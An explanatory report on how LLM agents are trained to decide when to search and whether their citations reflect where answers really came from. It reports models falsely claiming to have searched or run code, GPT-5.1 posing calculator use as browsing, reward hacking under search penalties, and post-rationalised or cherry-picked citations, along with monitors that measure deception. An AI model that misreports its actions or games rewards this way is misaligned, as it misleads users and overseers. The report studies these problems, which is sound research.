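A developer could tell a model to search less, but according to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discourage tool use cut calls on hard tasks that need them as well as on easy ones. Training might work better because it can draw on the model's own successes and failures over thousands of questions. What the model learns then depends heavily on what the developer rewards.

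### Learning from labels

In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai, Wu and colleagues trained a model to write markers along with its answer. Before each sentence, the model writes a marker to indicate whether to retrieve passages. If it retrieves, it writes further markers to indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence the model wrote from it, and how useful the response is.

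The labels came from GPT-4. For the retrieval marker, Asai and colleagues asked it whether web documents would help produce a better response. They collected 4,000 to 20,000 labels for each type of marker and used them to train a critic based on Llama 2 7B. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types. It then added markers to a large set of example answers, and a retriever added passages. They trained a second model to predict the resulting text, including the markers.

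A developer can make the finished model retrieve more or less often by changing how probable the retrieval marker must be to trigger a search. But GPT-4 labeled requests by whether they seemed to call for documents, without any information about what Llama 2 could recall. The method is therefore closer to deciding by the kind of question than by what the model can recall.

*When to Retrieve* based its training examples on which questions the model could answer from memory. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B each training question without any documents. If it was right, they trained it to give that answer directly. If it was wrong, they created two training examples. In one, the correct response was a marker requesting documents. In the other, the prompt included a relevant passage and the correct response was the answer.

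The researchers then tested the model, Adapt-LLM, on PopQA. The better of two versions requested documents for 84% of the questions. It got 38.2% of all questions right, compared with 36.6% for a model that always retrieved and 21.2% for one that never did. On the questions it answered from memory, it was right 62.9% of the time, while the always-retrieving model was right on only 57.7% of them, so skipping retrieval for those questions was sensible.

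The retriever was the weak point. On another set of questions, Adapt-LLM scored 89% with the correct passage and 22% with the passage the retriever chose. A wrong answer from memory therefore doesn't mean that a search will help. In the formula for the search decision, these labels help estimate p_memory but not p_search.

### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels for the search decision. The model attempts each question several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues published in 2025, lets a model write queries, read the results and continue reasoning before it answers. Its reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

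Many of these systems use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Four attempts use search, and all are right. The other four use memory, and three are right. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The average advantage is 0.38 for the attempts with search and −0.38 for those from memory. Training therefore pushes the model towards searching, even though it answered correctly from memory three times out of four.

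If all eight attempts are right, every advantage is zero. Nothing pushes the model back towards memory on questions it can answer either way.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from a condition much like the formula for the search decision. If training doesn't penalize using a tool, then c = 0, and even one more right answer in ten thousand justifies using it.

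Two experiments show models learning to search even when they don't need to. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a reward for the answer alone, and by the 50th training step nearly every attempt included a search. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a published Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. The model searched for every question and got 39.4% right, but it could answer 27.6% correctly from memory, so more than a quarter of the questions needed no search. A model trained without search also got 27.6% right, so learning to search added about 12 points.

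Reinforcement learning can lead a model to search less or more. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a model's average number of turns per question fell from about 30 to 24 during training, even though length and repetition weren't penalized. The model tended to repeat itself at first, so training could improve its answers by removing the repetition. In *VGR-Searcher* (2026), which works with images as well as text, tool calls rose from 143 to 175 per attempt.

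Search-R1 can also stop searching too soon. In an example from *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), it assumed that the University of Pennsylvania was a Catholic institution and ended its search. So a model that searches for every question can still search too little on some of them.

### Charging for each search

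The obvious remedy is to make searches cost something during training. OTC, a method from 2025, does this by penalising search calls. Lin and colleagues tested a simplified version of the idea:

reward = 1 − 0.05 × number of searches, if the answer is right
reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

A right answer scores 1 from memory and 0.9 after two searches. IKEA, also from 2025, likewise scores right answers lower when the model searched more, but it adds a bonus for wrong answers if the model searched. This gives the model some incentive to keep using search when its memory fails.

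A search penalty of 0.05 lowers the expected reward only slightly, but GRPO can make its effect much stronger because it divides differences in reward by their standard deviation. If one search gives the model an 80% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so answering from memory has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 76%. Now suppose all eight attempts at a question are right, four with one search and four with none. The rewards are 0.95 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.025, and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four attempts were wrong and four were right. Training can therefore discourage a harmless search on an easy question as strongly as a wrong answer on a harder one, and a model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones will search less on both.

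This may partly explain why the simplified penalty led to under-search. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters got 33.2% of questions right with the penalty, compared with 38.1% under Search-R1's reward. Memory wasn't enough for 64% of the questions it chose to answer without searching. Tang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty, and training collapsed around step 250 after a sharp fall in searches. They call this reward hacking, meaning the model avoids the penalty without learning when it needs to search.

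A similar penalty worked well for a different tool. Zeng and colleagues deducted 0.05 each time a model ran Python code while solving maths problems. Calls fell by 67% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 61% for one with 32 billion. Accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger one. One likely reason is that a model can often do a calculation by reasoning, but can't work out a birthplace it never learned. Zeng and colleagues also added the penalty only after the models had learned to use the tool.

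Another option is to base the reward partly on the model's confidence. Tang and colleagues describe *Search Wisely* (2025) as reducing needless searches by making the model less uncertain. This works only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to whether it is right, and often it isn't.

### Training the decision separately

AdaSearch, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, avoids penalties by teaching the model to answer first and to decide later.

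In the first stage, the model attempts each training question under two prompts, one that requires it to answer from memory and one that lets it search. Right answers score 1 under both. GRPO compares each attempt only with others under the same prompt. In the earlier example with eight attempts, the three right answers from memory would get a positive advantage and would no longer be compared with the successful searches.

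The second stage trains the search decision:

1. The model answers a question K times from memory.
2. Software calculates the solve rate p, the share of those answers that are right.
3. The question gets the label "yes" (memory is enough) if p is at least a threshold ρ, and "no" otherwise. Lin and colleagues set ρ at 0.5.
4. The model reasons about whether it knows the answer, then says yes or no. It scores 1 if this matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

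With K = 8, five right answers give p = 0.625 and the label "yes", while three give p = 0.375 and the label "no". More samples make the labels more reliable, but the method still worked fairly well with only one sample.

When a user asks a question, the model first makes the yes-or-no decision, then receives either the memory prompt or the search prompt. This prevents it from searching after deciding that it can answer from memory. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested had a related problem. They kept querying a source after judging it useless.

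#### Scoring the decision

The number of searches is a poor measure of this skill, because it doesn't distinguish needed searches from needless ones. Lin and colleagues instead compare each decision with whether the model can answer correctly from memory. They combine two shares:

- precision (P): of the questions the model answered from memory, the share for which memory was enough
- recall (R): of the questions for which memory was enough, the share the model answered from memory

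The *search-decision F1 score* is then

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Suppose memory is enough for 30 out of 100 questions, and a model answers 40 from memory, including 20 of those 30. Precision is 20/40 = 50%, recall is 20/30 = 67%, and F1 is 57%. A model that searches on every question gets an F1 of zero, as the Search-R1 model did.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 3B: right answers | Qwen2.5 3B: F1 | Llama 3.2 3B: right answers | Llama 3.2 3B: F1 |
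|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Fixed penalty per search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 36.2% | 53.4% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 47.7% | 37.5% | 57.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 39.0% | 60.6% |

AdaSearch made the best decisions about when to search. It searched 34–38% less than Search-R1 and lost only about two points of accuracy, a smaller loss than with IKEA or the fixed penalty.

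Comparing AdaSearch's F1 score with Search-R1's makes the improvement look larger than it is, because a model that always searches scores about zero by definition. A fairer baseline is a model that never searches. Lin and colleagues give such models an F1 equal to their accuracy, 23.1% for Qwen and 29.6% for Llama. This seems to be a mistake, because a model that never searches has perfect recall, so its F1 must be higher than its accuracy. Recalculating F1 from the accuracy on each set of questions gives averages of about 36% for Qwen and 44% for Llama, which AdaSearch still clearly beats.

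Its decisions are far from reliable, though. When the Qwen version chose to answer from memory, memory was enough only 45% of the time, compared with 53% for the Llama version. Overall accuracy fell so little partly because a search would also have failed on many of the questions where memory wasn't enough.

F1 also counts a needless search and a missed one as equally bad, even if the needless search is for the capital of France and the missed one is about how much to drink while taking OxyContin. The threshold ρ has a similar problem, because the right value depends on the question. With the values used earlier for the search decision, the assistant should answer from memory only if it has at least an 85% chance of being right, well above the 0.5 that Lin and colleagues used. When they raised ρ above 0.5, F1 fell but accuracy rose, because the model searched more. A developer who chose the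 threshold with the best F1 would therefore get a less accurate assistant.

### A penalty that depends on the question

Tang and colleagues kept the penalty on searches but applied it only where a search seemed unnecessary. Their method, SAAS, has the model attempt each training question four times without search and four times with it.

| What the attempts show | Penalty on right answers |
|---|---|
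| At least two right without search | 0.05 for every search |
| None right without search, at least one right with it | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest used in a right attempt |
| Anything else | None |

Suppose the model never gets a question right from memory, and its shortest successful attempt used one search. A right answer after one search then scores 1, while a right answer after three scores 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. This scoring discourages the model from searching further once it has the answer, without discouraging the search it needs.

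SAAS applies the penalty only after the model has learned to search well, when its scores have stopped improving. Without that delay, the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. SAAS also keeps updating which questions need a search, because this changes during training. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Labeling the questions only once, using the original model, reduced accuracy to 42.8%.

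The next table compares SAAS with training that rewards only the answer. Needless searching is the share of questions answerable from memory on which the model still searched.

| Model | Training | Right answers | Searches per question | Needless searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Answer only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer only | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% |
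| Qwen2.5 7B | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Answer only | 53.6% | 2.21 | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | SAAS | 52.8% | 1.25 | 47.5% |

SAAS removed roughly half or more of the searches, but the models still searched on about half of the questions they could have answered from memory. Tang and colleagues' own baseline searched 100% of the time, while Search-R1 searched 82.8% of the time in their test, so rewarding only the answer doesn't always produce a model that searches every time.

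These figures imply that SAAS saved between 120 and 160 searches for each additional wrong answer. At $5 per thousand searches, the price Xie and colleagues used, that is a saving of 60 to 80 cents. Most people would accept one more wrong answer to save that much on trivia questions, but not on questions about drug doses.

The extra mistakes were mostly on questions that require several facts. The 7-billion-parameter model did as well as before on TriviaQA, a set of mostly single-fact questions, but fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA, which requires evidence from more than one page. So SAAS still causes some under-search where searching is most useful.

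*KnowGPO* (2026) checks whether a model trained to avoid redundant searches also gives up early on hard questions. Its model averaged 9.8 turns on questions that it solved and an ordinary GRPO model didn't, and 10.9 on questions that neither solved. This is some evidence that the model adjusts to the question, but the difference is only about one turn, and searching more on questions it doesn't solve isn't necessarily a good sign.

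### Larger models and the live web

AdaSearch and SAAS are promising for small models answering short factual questions. Neither paper tests a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and both use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A frontier assistant knows far more and searches a web that contains scams, planted stories and outdated pages. More of its searches could be needless, since it can answer more from memory, but these experiments can't show how much accuracy it would lose by searching less.

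A more basic problem is that both methods decide whether memory is enough by comparing the model's answers with an answer key, which can go out of date. The frozen Wikipedia hides this because its facts don't change. If a developer had labelled "Who is the Pope?" in April 2025, a model that answered "Francis" every time would have had a solve rate of 100%. Training would have taught it not to search, and a month later it would have been confidently wrong. Refreshing the labels during training, as SAAS does, wouldn't help after the model's release. A developer would have to label questions about changing facts "search" regardless of the solve rate, and so would again be relying on rules about kinds of question.

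Some later work trains larger models on the live web, but with a different aim. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that practised with Google results. In its search training, a penalty began after a set number of search rounds and grew with each extra round. Repeated queries also brought a small penalty. Because the roughly 2,000 training questions all required web search, the model could learn when to stop searching but not when to answer without searching.

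*LexiHorizon* (2026) even rewards the model for searching more. An attempt that earns a reward for its answer gets 0.5% extra for each tool call, up to 15% for 30 calls. This makes sense for questions where the model may have to reword its query many times before it finds the right page, but it would also reward unnecessary calls on questions the model can answer from memory, such as the capital of France.

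For difficult research, searching too little may be a bigger danger than searching too much. In *SciExplore* (2026), systems that searched more did better on scientific tasks, and GPT-5.1 with search averaged fewer than two searches per question and scored poorly. The systems differ in other ways too, so the extra searches may not fully explain the results. But a developer who trained an assistant only on trivia could teach it to stop searching too early on tasks like these.

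Developers might also introduce search earlier in training. *Search From the Start* (2026) adds examples of searching to a model's initial training on text, so that it learns to look up information to fill gaps in its knowledge. The benefits lasted through later training, but the model still has to recognise where those gaps are.

### No credit for a source

All the rewards that discourage searching score a correct answer from memory at least as high as the same answer with a page the reader can open, which means setting v to zero in the formula. People who favour searching by default would reject that assumption. Some of the searches that Lin and colleagues and Tang and colleagues count as needless would have given a reader something to check.

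Self-RAG is a partial exception because it can prefer sentences that a retrieved passage supports, but only after it has decided to retrieve.

A developer could also reward the model for citing a source that supports its answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, each search subtracts 0.05, and citing a supporting page adds 0.1. If one search finds such a page with probability s, a right answer after that search scores 0.95 + 0.1s on average. When s is above 0.5, this is more than the 1 that a right answer scores without searching. Since most pages that assistants cite support their claims, the model would probably go back to searching for nearly everything, including facts it already knows, such as the capital of France.

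A smaller bonus would avoid this, and so would a bonus only for claims a reader might reasonably doubt. Either way, the software would have to check that the page supports the claim. Otherwise, the model could earn the bonus by attaching any link.

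## Does the stated source match the real one?

Suppose an assistant writes, "I searched and found that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk in 1991," and links to a history of the club. Even if the date is right, the assistant may be misleading the reader about where it came from:

- The history gives the date, but the assistant already remembered it and added the link afterwards.
- The assistant never ran a search, or never opened the history.
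- The assistant did search, but the pages it read named only the band and the club. It added the year from memory and presented it as something it had found.

Comparing the claim with the linked page would expose the missing year. If the history gives the date, though, the comparison would miss the other two problems, because the claim is true, the page supports it, and only the assistant's account of what it did is false.

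### Support and influence

Support and influence can each occur without the other, so there are four possibilities.

| | The page influenced the claim | The page had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | Faithful citation | Post-rationalised citation |
| The page doesn't support the claim | Misread source | Stray citation |

An audit that finds support for 89% of claims gives the total for the top row but doesn't show how that total splits between the two columns.

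Some products look for sources to link after the model has written its answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that these links can't show where the answer came from, even if the model read other pages first. A model that writes its citations along with the answer might cite faithfully, but nothing guarantees it.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations reflect where an answer comes from, using Command R+, a model Cohere built for answering from documents. The model first predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with them. For each question, the researchers gave it five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase from its answer that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage with nothing to connect it to the question, and asked the question again.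 If the citations reflect the answer's real source, the added phrase shouldn't lead the model to cite that passage.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the runs in which the model repeated the original phrase, which it did 63–70% of the time.

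The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory. The passage it originally cited seems to have stayed in its input, so the model could have read the answer there and cited the altered passage as well. The 57% is a share of planted phrases, not of the model's ordinary citations, as the paper's abstract suggests. The gap between 12% and 57% suggests that the rest of the passage mattered, since a passage about large penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" looks much more like a source than a random one does.

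### Removing a passage or changing it

A more direct test of influence is to alter the cited page and ask again. An experimenter can delete the passage or change a fact in it.

Either test can mislead on its own. If the model still answers "Berlin" after the sentence about Germany's capital is removed, it may have relied on that sentence before and only now be answering from memory. If it still answers "Berlin" when the sentence is changed to name Bonn, it may have read the sentence and rejected it. A small, plausible change works better than an absurd one, because the models in *ClashEval* were more likely to reject absurd changes.

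The two tests reveal more when an experimenter uses both.

| What the model did | After deleting the passage | After changing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Took the claim from the page | The claim disappears, unless the model also remembers it | The answer follows the page |
| Remembered the claim and checked it | The claim survives | The model changes its answer or mentions the conflict |
| Remembered the claim and attached a link | The claim survives | The answer stays the same |

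Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned the deletion test into a measurement. They distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that agrees with it. Their method is contributive and has four steps:

1. Software splits the pages in the model's input into sentences.
2. It deletes a random set of them, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying.
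3. It calculates how probable the model's original answer is, given only the sentences that remain.
4. It repeats this with other random sets, then fits a formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The formula is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and b is a constant. The variable v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, and w₁ is that sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds, which is easier to fit than p because it can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1.

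Suppose the answer has a probability of 90% with every sentence present, 50% without sentence A and 90% without sentence B. The log-odds are 2.2, 0 and 2.2. A sentence's score is how far the log-odds fall when it is removed, so A scores 2.2 and B scores 0. If every sentence scores close to zero, the answer probably came from memory.

In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the input had 98 sentences, and 32 runs with random sentences deleted were enough to identify the two that mattered most. This works with so few runs because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and the fitting method pushes the other scores to zero. Deleting one sentence at a time would take 98 runs and would miss a fact that appears on two pages, because the model could still read it on the other page.

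The scores can also explain mistakes. If the model misread a sentence, a support audit shows only that no page supports the claim, while *ContextCite* can identify that sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the method to find text that an attacker had planted to control the answer.

The method can miss a passage's influence when it scores a single phrase, because it keeps the earlier words of the answer in place. In the Hemingway example, every word of *The Sun Also Rises* after the first would get a score near zero, even though a passage had prompted the title.

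*ContextCite* also requires the probability of each token and the ability to rerun the model on edited pages. Developers have both, but people using a finished assistant usually have neither.

### Searching for an answer the model already has

An assistant that searches dozens of times to answer a hard question may already have guessed the answer before it opens the page it cites. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) looks for signs of this, starting with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that developers use to test long web searches. With all tools removed, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 20.4%. Six models averaged 38.9% across BrowseComp and three other tests of assistants with tools.

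In these figures, a question counts as answered if any of four attempts was right. If the attempts are independent, a model could score 44.5% with only a 14% chance of being right on each attempt, since 1 − 0.86⁴ is about 0.45. A user relying on the model's memory alone would therefore get a right answer less often than the headline figure suggests. Memory is still very useful to a model that can search, because the model can look up each guess.

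The models did seem to search this way. Using a fixed collection of documents, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries built on information from the model's own reasoning that it hadn't yet retrieved, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, models used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

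The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. The models answered an average of 6.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that models use search mainly to confirm what they already believe, but the search results clearly led these models to abandon most of their right answers. If they had ignored the results, they would have given their remembered answers and scored about 26%.

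The researchers had people write 335 new questions to test how well models search when memory can't help. Each question depends on at least one fact from the previous 90 days, taken from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. They left out widely reported events. Every model scored below 2% without tools. The table gives average scores over four attempts with search for five of the 11 models.

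| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

The 11 models scored an average of 29 points lower on the new questions. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem inherently harder. Much of the difference probably comes from memory, although recent, obscure facts may also appear on fewer pages, which could hurt the models more than it hurt people.

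The new questions will also become easier to answer from memory as training cutoffs move later. Claude Fable 5.1 has a June 2026 cutoff, so its training data may already include some of the facts that were new when *LiveBrowseComp* appeared in May.

When an assistant links to a page about an older, well-documented subject, it may often be using the page to confirm a guess it had already made. It usually has to get the answer from a page when asked about an obscure event from last month.

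### Is it wrong to remember first and check afterwards?

People often look up things they already remember. A doctor who remembers a dose but looks it up before writing a prescription is being careful. The check is useful because the doctor would change the dose if the reference book gave a different one.

How much a check is worth depends on how easily it could have failed. Let p be the chance that the remembered answer is right, a the chance that a search seems to confirm a right answer, and b the chance that it seems to confirm a wrong one. After a search that seems to confirm the answer, the chance that it is right is

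pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose p = 0.8 and a = 0.9. If b = 0.3, the confirmation raises the chance of being right from 80% to 92%. If b = 0.8, the chance rises only to 82%, so the search adds almost nothing.

A model can raise b by putting its guess in the query. A search for "Oasis Boardwalk first gig" will mostly find pages that mention Oasis, while "bands whose first gig was at the Boardwalk" might turn up a different band. The model could also search for evidence against its guess, which would make a confirmation more informative.

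Recalling an answer before searching is therefore not a fault if the search could have revealed a mistake and the model would have corrected it. The citation arguably also meets Wallat and colleagues' condition that the page must have a causal effect on the answer, because the model would have changed its answer if the page had disagreed.

The assistant can still misdescribe the process by saying "I found this in the club's history" when it would be accurate to say "I remembered this and checked it against the club's history." The difference matters to a reader deciding how much the page adds, because one page that agrees is weaker evidence than it sounds if the model was looking for agreement.

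### Searches that never happened

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code for users when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave models tasks they couldn't complete as asked. In some, it disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, and in others it asked about an image it hadn't provided. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

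| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Coding | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on similar impossible tasks, so some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of test.

Deception was less common in ordinary use. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's for deception of any kind, including minor cases. On a separate set of test conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it detected 84% of the deceptive responses. If it were equally accurate in ordinary use, the true rates would be 4.8 × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 4.6%, for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking. They could be lower, because a smaller share of a monitor's flags are correct when deception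 is rarer.

GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in one category. It more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them, although in many of these cases it had no relevant source to cite.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which the model gets a task that normally requires a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't disclose that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These results aren't comparable with those from 2025, because a model can now fail just by not mentioning the missing tool. OpenAI also ran the test without the standing instructions its products use to prevent such deception, so ChatGPT users may see fewer failures.

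Progress between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra was uneven. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 was less deceptive than GPT-5.4 in some categories and more deceptive in others. It also seemed to make up facts more often, though OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the test conversations caused some false alarms.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, because a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes using a calculator to avoid citations among the deceptive behaviours it measures.

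Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often such problems would occur by having a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of this calculator trick per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or about one in 2,800. They think the main cause of the gap was that their simulation didn't fully match the real product. Although the behaviour is rare, a developer can't assume that a test before release will predict its rate accurately.

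### What a log can settle

A product's log can record each query, the results it returned, the pages the assistant opened and any errors. The software around the model writes the log, so reviewers don't have to rely on the model's account. If an assistant claims to have read three pages and a complete log contains no page requests, the claim is false. Reviewers still have to check what each request contained, because a count of browser calls alone would have made GPT-5.1 look more diligent than it was.

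Logs can also show whether an assistant opened a page or only found it. In the tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, one tool returned up to ten search results and another fetched full pages. If an assistant with such tools cites a page that appeared only in its search results, the log will show that it never opened the page. Even if it did open the page, the text may no longer have been in the model's input when it wrote the answer, because many assistants summarise earlier material during long searches to save space. The log therefore also needs to store the exact input the model had at that point.

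Even a complete log doesn't record whether the model took "Berlin" from the page or from memory.

There are sometimes clues to where a fact came from. If the model's written reasoning mentions 1991 before the user or any page has, the year came from memory. If an assistant gives Paraguay's population as 6,972,807 just after opening a page with that number, it almost certainly took the figure from the page, because the figure is so exact. But when a familiar fact first appears on a page, the model may have known it already. To find out whether the page affected the answer, the developer has to delete or change the passage and run the model again, which is much easier if the log includes the original input.

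## Can a model be trained to be honest about its sources?

A model that has learned to cite tends to do so whether or not it used the page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had six open models answer questions from retrieved passages, then changed a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked again. Of the answers that gave either the old or the new number, 1.2% to 15.7%, depending on the model, gave the old one, which could only have come from the model's memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers that gave the old number still had a citation, about the same share as among answers that followed the passages.

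The rates depend on how much the numbers were changed. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory instead of the page 8.2% of the time when dates were shifted by 18 to 40 years, and 4.6% when they were shifted by two to five. The test also counts only cases where the model kept its remembered answer despite a different one on the page, so a claim that the model remembered but would have changed to match the page counts as coming from the page.

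Most attempts to train models to cite better have rewarded them for citing pages that support their claims. It is easier to check whether a page supports a claim than whether the model used the page.

### Human judges and quotations

Citations were first used in this kind of training to help people grade answers, because a grader can decide whether a quotation supports a claim much faster than they can research the claim. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, follow links and collect quotations, then write an answer from them. People compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used their choices to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answer a person would prefer.

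The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and gave the one the reward model scored highest. Graders preferred its answers to answers that people had written using the same browser 56% of the time. With the citations removed, they preferred its answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that graders will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. When someone asked whether a wish would come true if they dreamed about it, the model replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true. The researchers also thought citations could make such answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely on them too much.

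The next year, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that supported each answer with a quotation from a web page. Software ensured that the quotation was exact. Graders judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. If the reward model gave an answer a low score, the software could replace it with "I don't know".

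| Questions | Good answers when it answered everything | Good answers when it answered about 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions from Google searches | 80% | 90% |
| Requests for explanations from Reddit | 67% | 80% |

The two sets had only 115 and 121 questions, and the researchers had filtered them in ways that probably made them easier to answer with a source. Still, abstaining clearly helped, and the score could be used to judge an answer after a search, when a model's own confidence is often least reliable.

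GopherCite did much worse on questions designed to attract false answers. Graders found 59% of its answers to these questions plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Few pages say that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so a model that must quote something has little else to choose from. Menick and colleagues point out that a true statement such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is also hard to support with a short quotation.

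GopherCite wrote its answer before the quotation. It had the pages in its input throughout, so it may well have used them. But the reward model received only the question, the answer and the quotation, so it couldn't check whether the quotation had led to the answer. Menick and colleagues say their method doesn't try to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the claim.

### Automatic judges

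Human grading is slow, so developers now often use a language model as the judge. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports. Most of its reward came from lists of things a good report should contain, but part of it depended on citations:

citation reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V

V is the share of citations that point to a text the model retrieved, which discourages invented references. F is the average score of the claims in the report. The judge gives a cited claim a recall r of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a precision p of 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The claim's score is 2rp ÷ (r + p). *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

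| How the model handles a claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Cites a text that fully supports it | 1 |
| Cites a relevant text that partly supports it | 0.67 |
| Cites a relevant text that doesn't support it | 0 |
| Cites nothing, and the claim needs a source | 0 |
| Cites nothing, and the claim needs no source | 1 |

Suppose a report has four claims that need sources. Retrieved pages fully support three of them, and the model remembers the fourth. If it includes the fourth and says honestly that it is from memory, F is 0.75 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85. If it attaches a page that partly supports the claim, F is about 0.92 and the reward is 0.95. The reward is 1 if it leaves the claim out, or if it finds a page that fully supports the claim, even though that citation is post-rationalised. Being honest about the claim's provenance therefore earns a lower reward than any of these three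 alternatives.

A model can therefore raise its score by claiming less, or by adding easy claims that a page is sure to support. The rest of the reward in *DR Tulu* partly prevents this, because a report that leaves out important points loses marks for content. A model can also raise its score by copying the retrieved text word for word, much as Bing Chat did in 2023. Shao and colleagues had a language model look for such habits during training and write new grading rules against them.

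The citation reward may have had little effect anyway. When the researchers split a training run in two and removed the reward from one branch, both branches performed about equally well. By contrast, *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that a reward that took account of citations did help. A 4-billion-parameter search model improved as the weight on this reward rose from zero to 0.3, then got worse at higher weights, apparently because training put too little emphasis on finding the right answer. The model could get the extra reward only when its answer was right, however good the evidence it cited.

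#### Citing more

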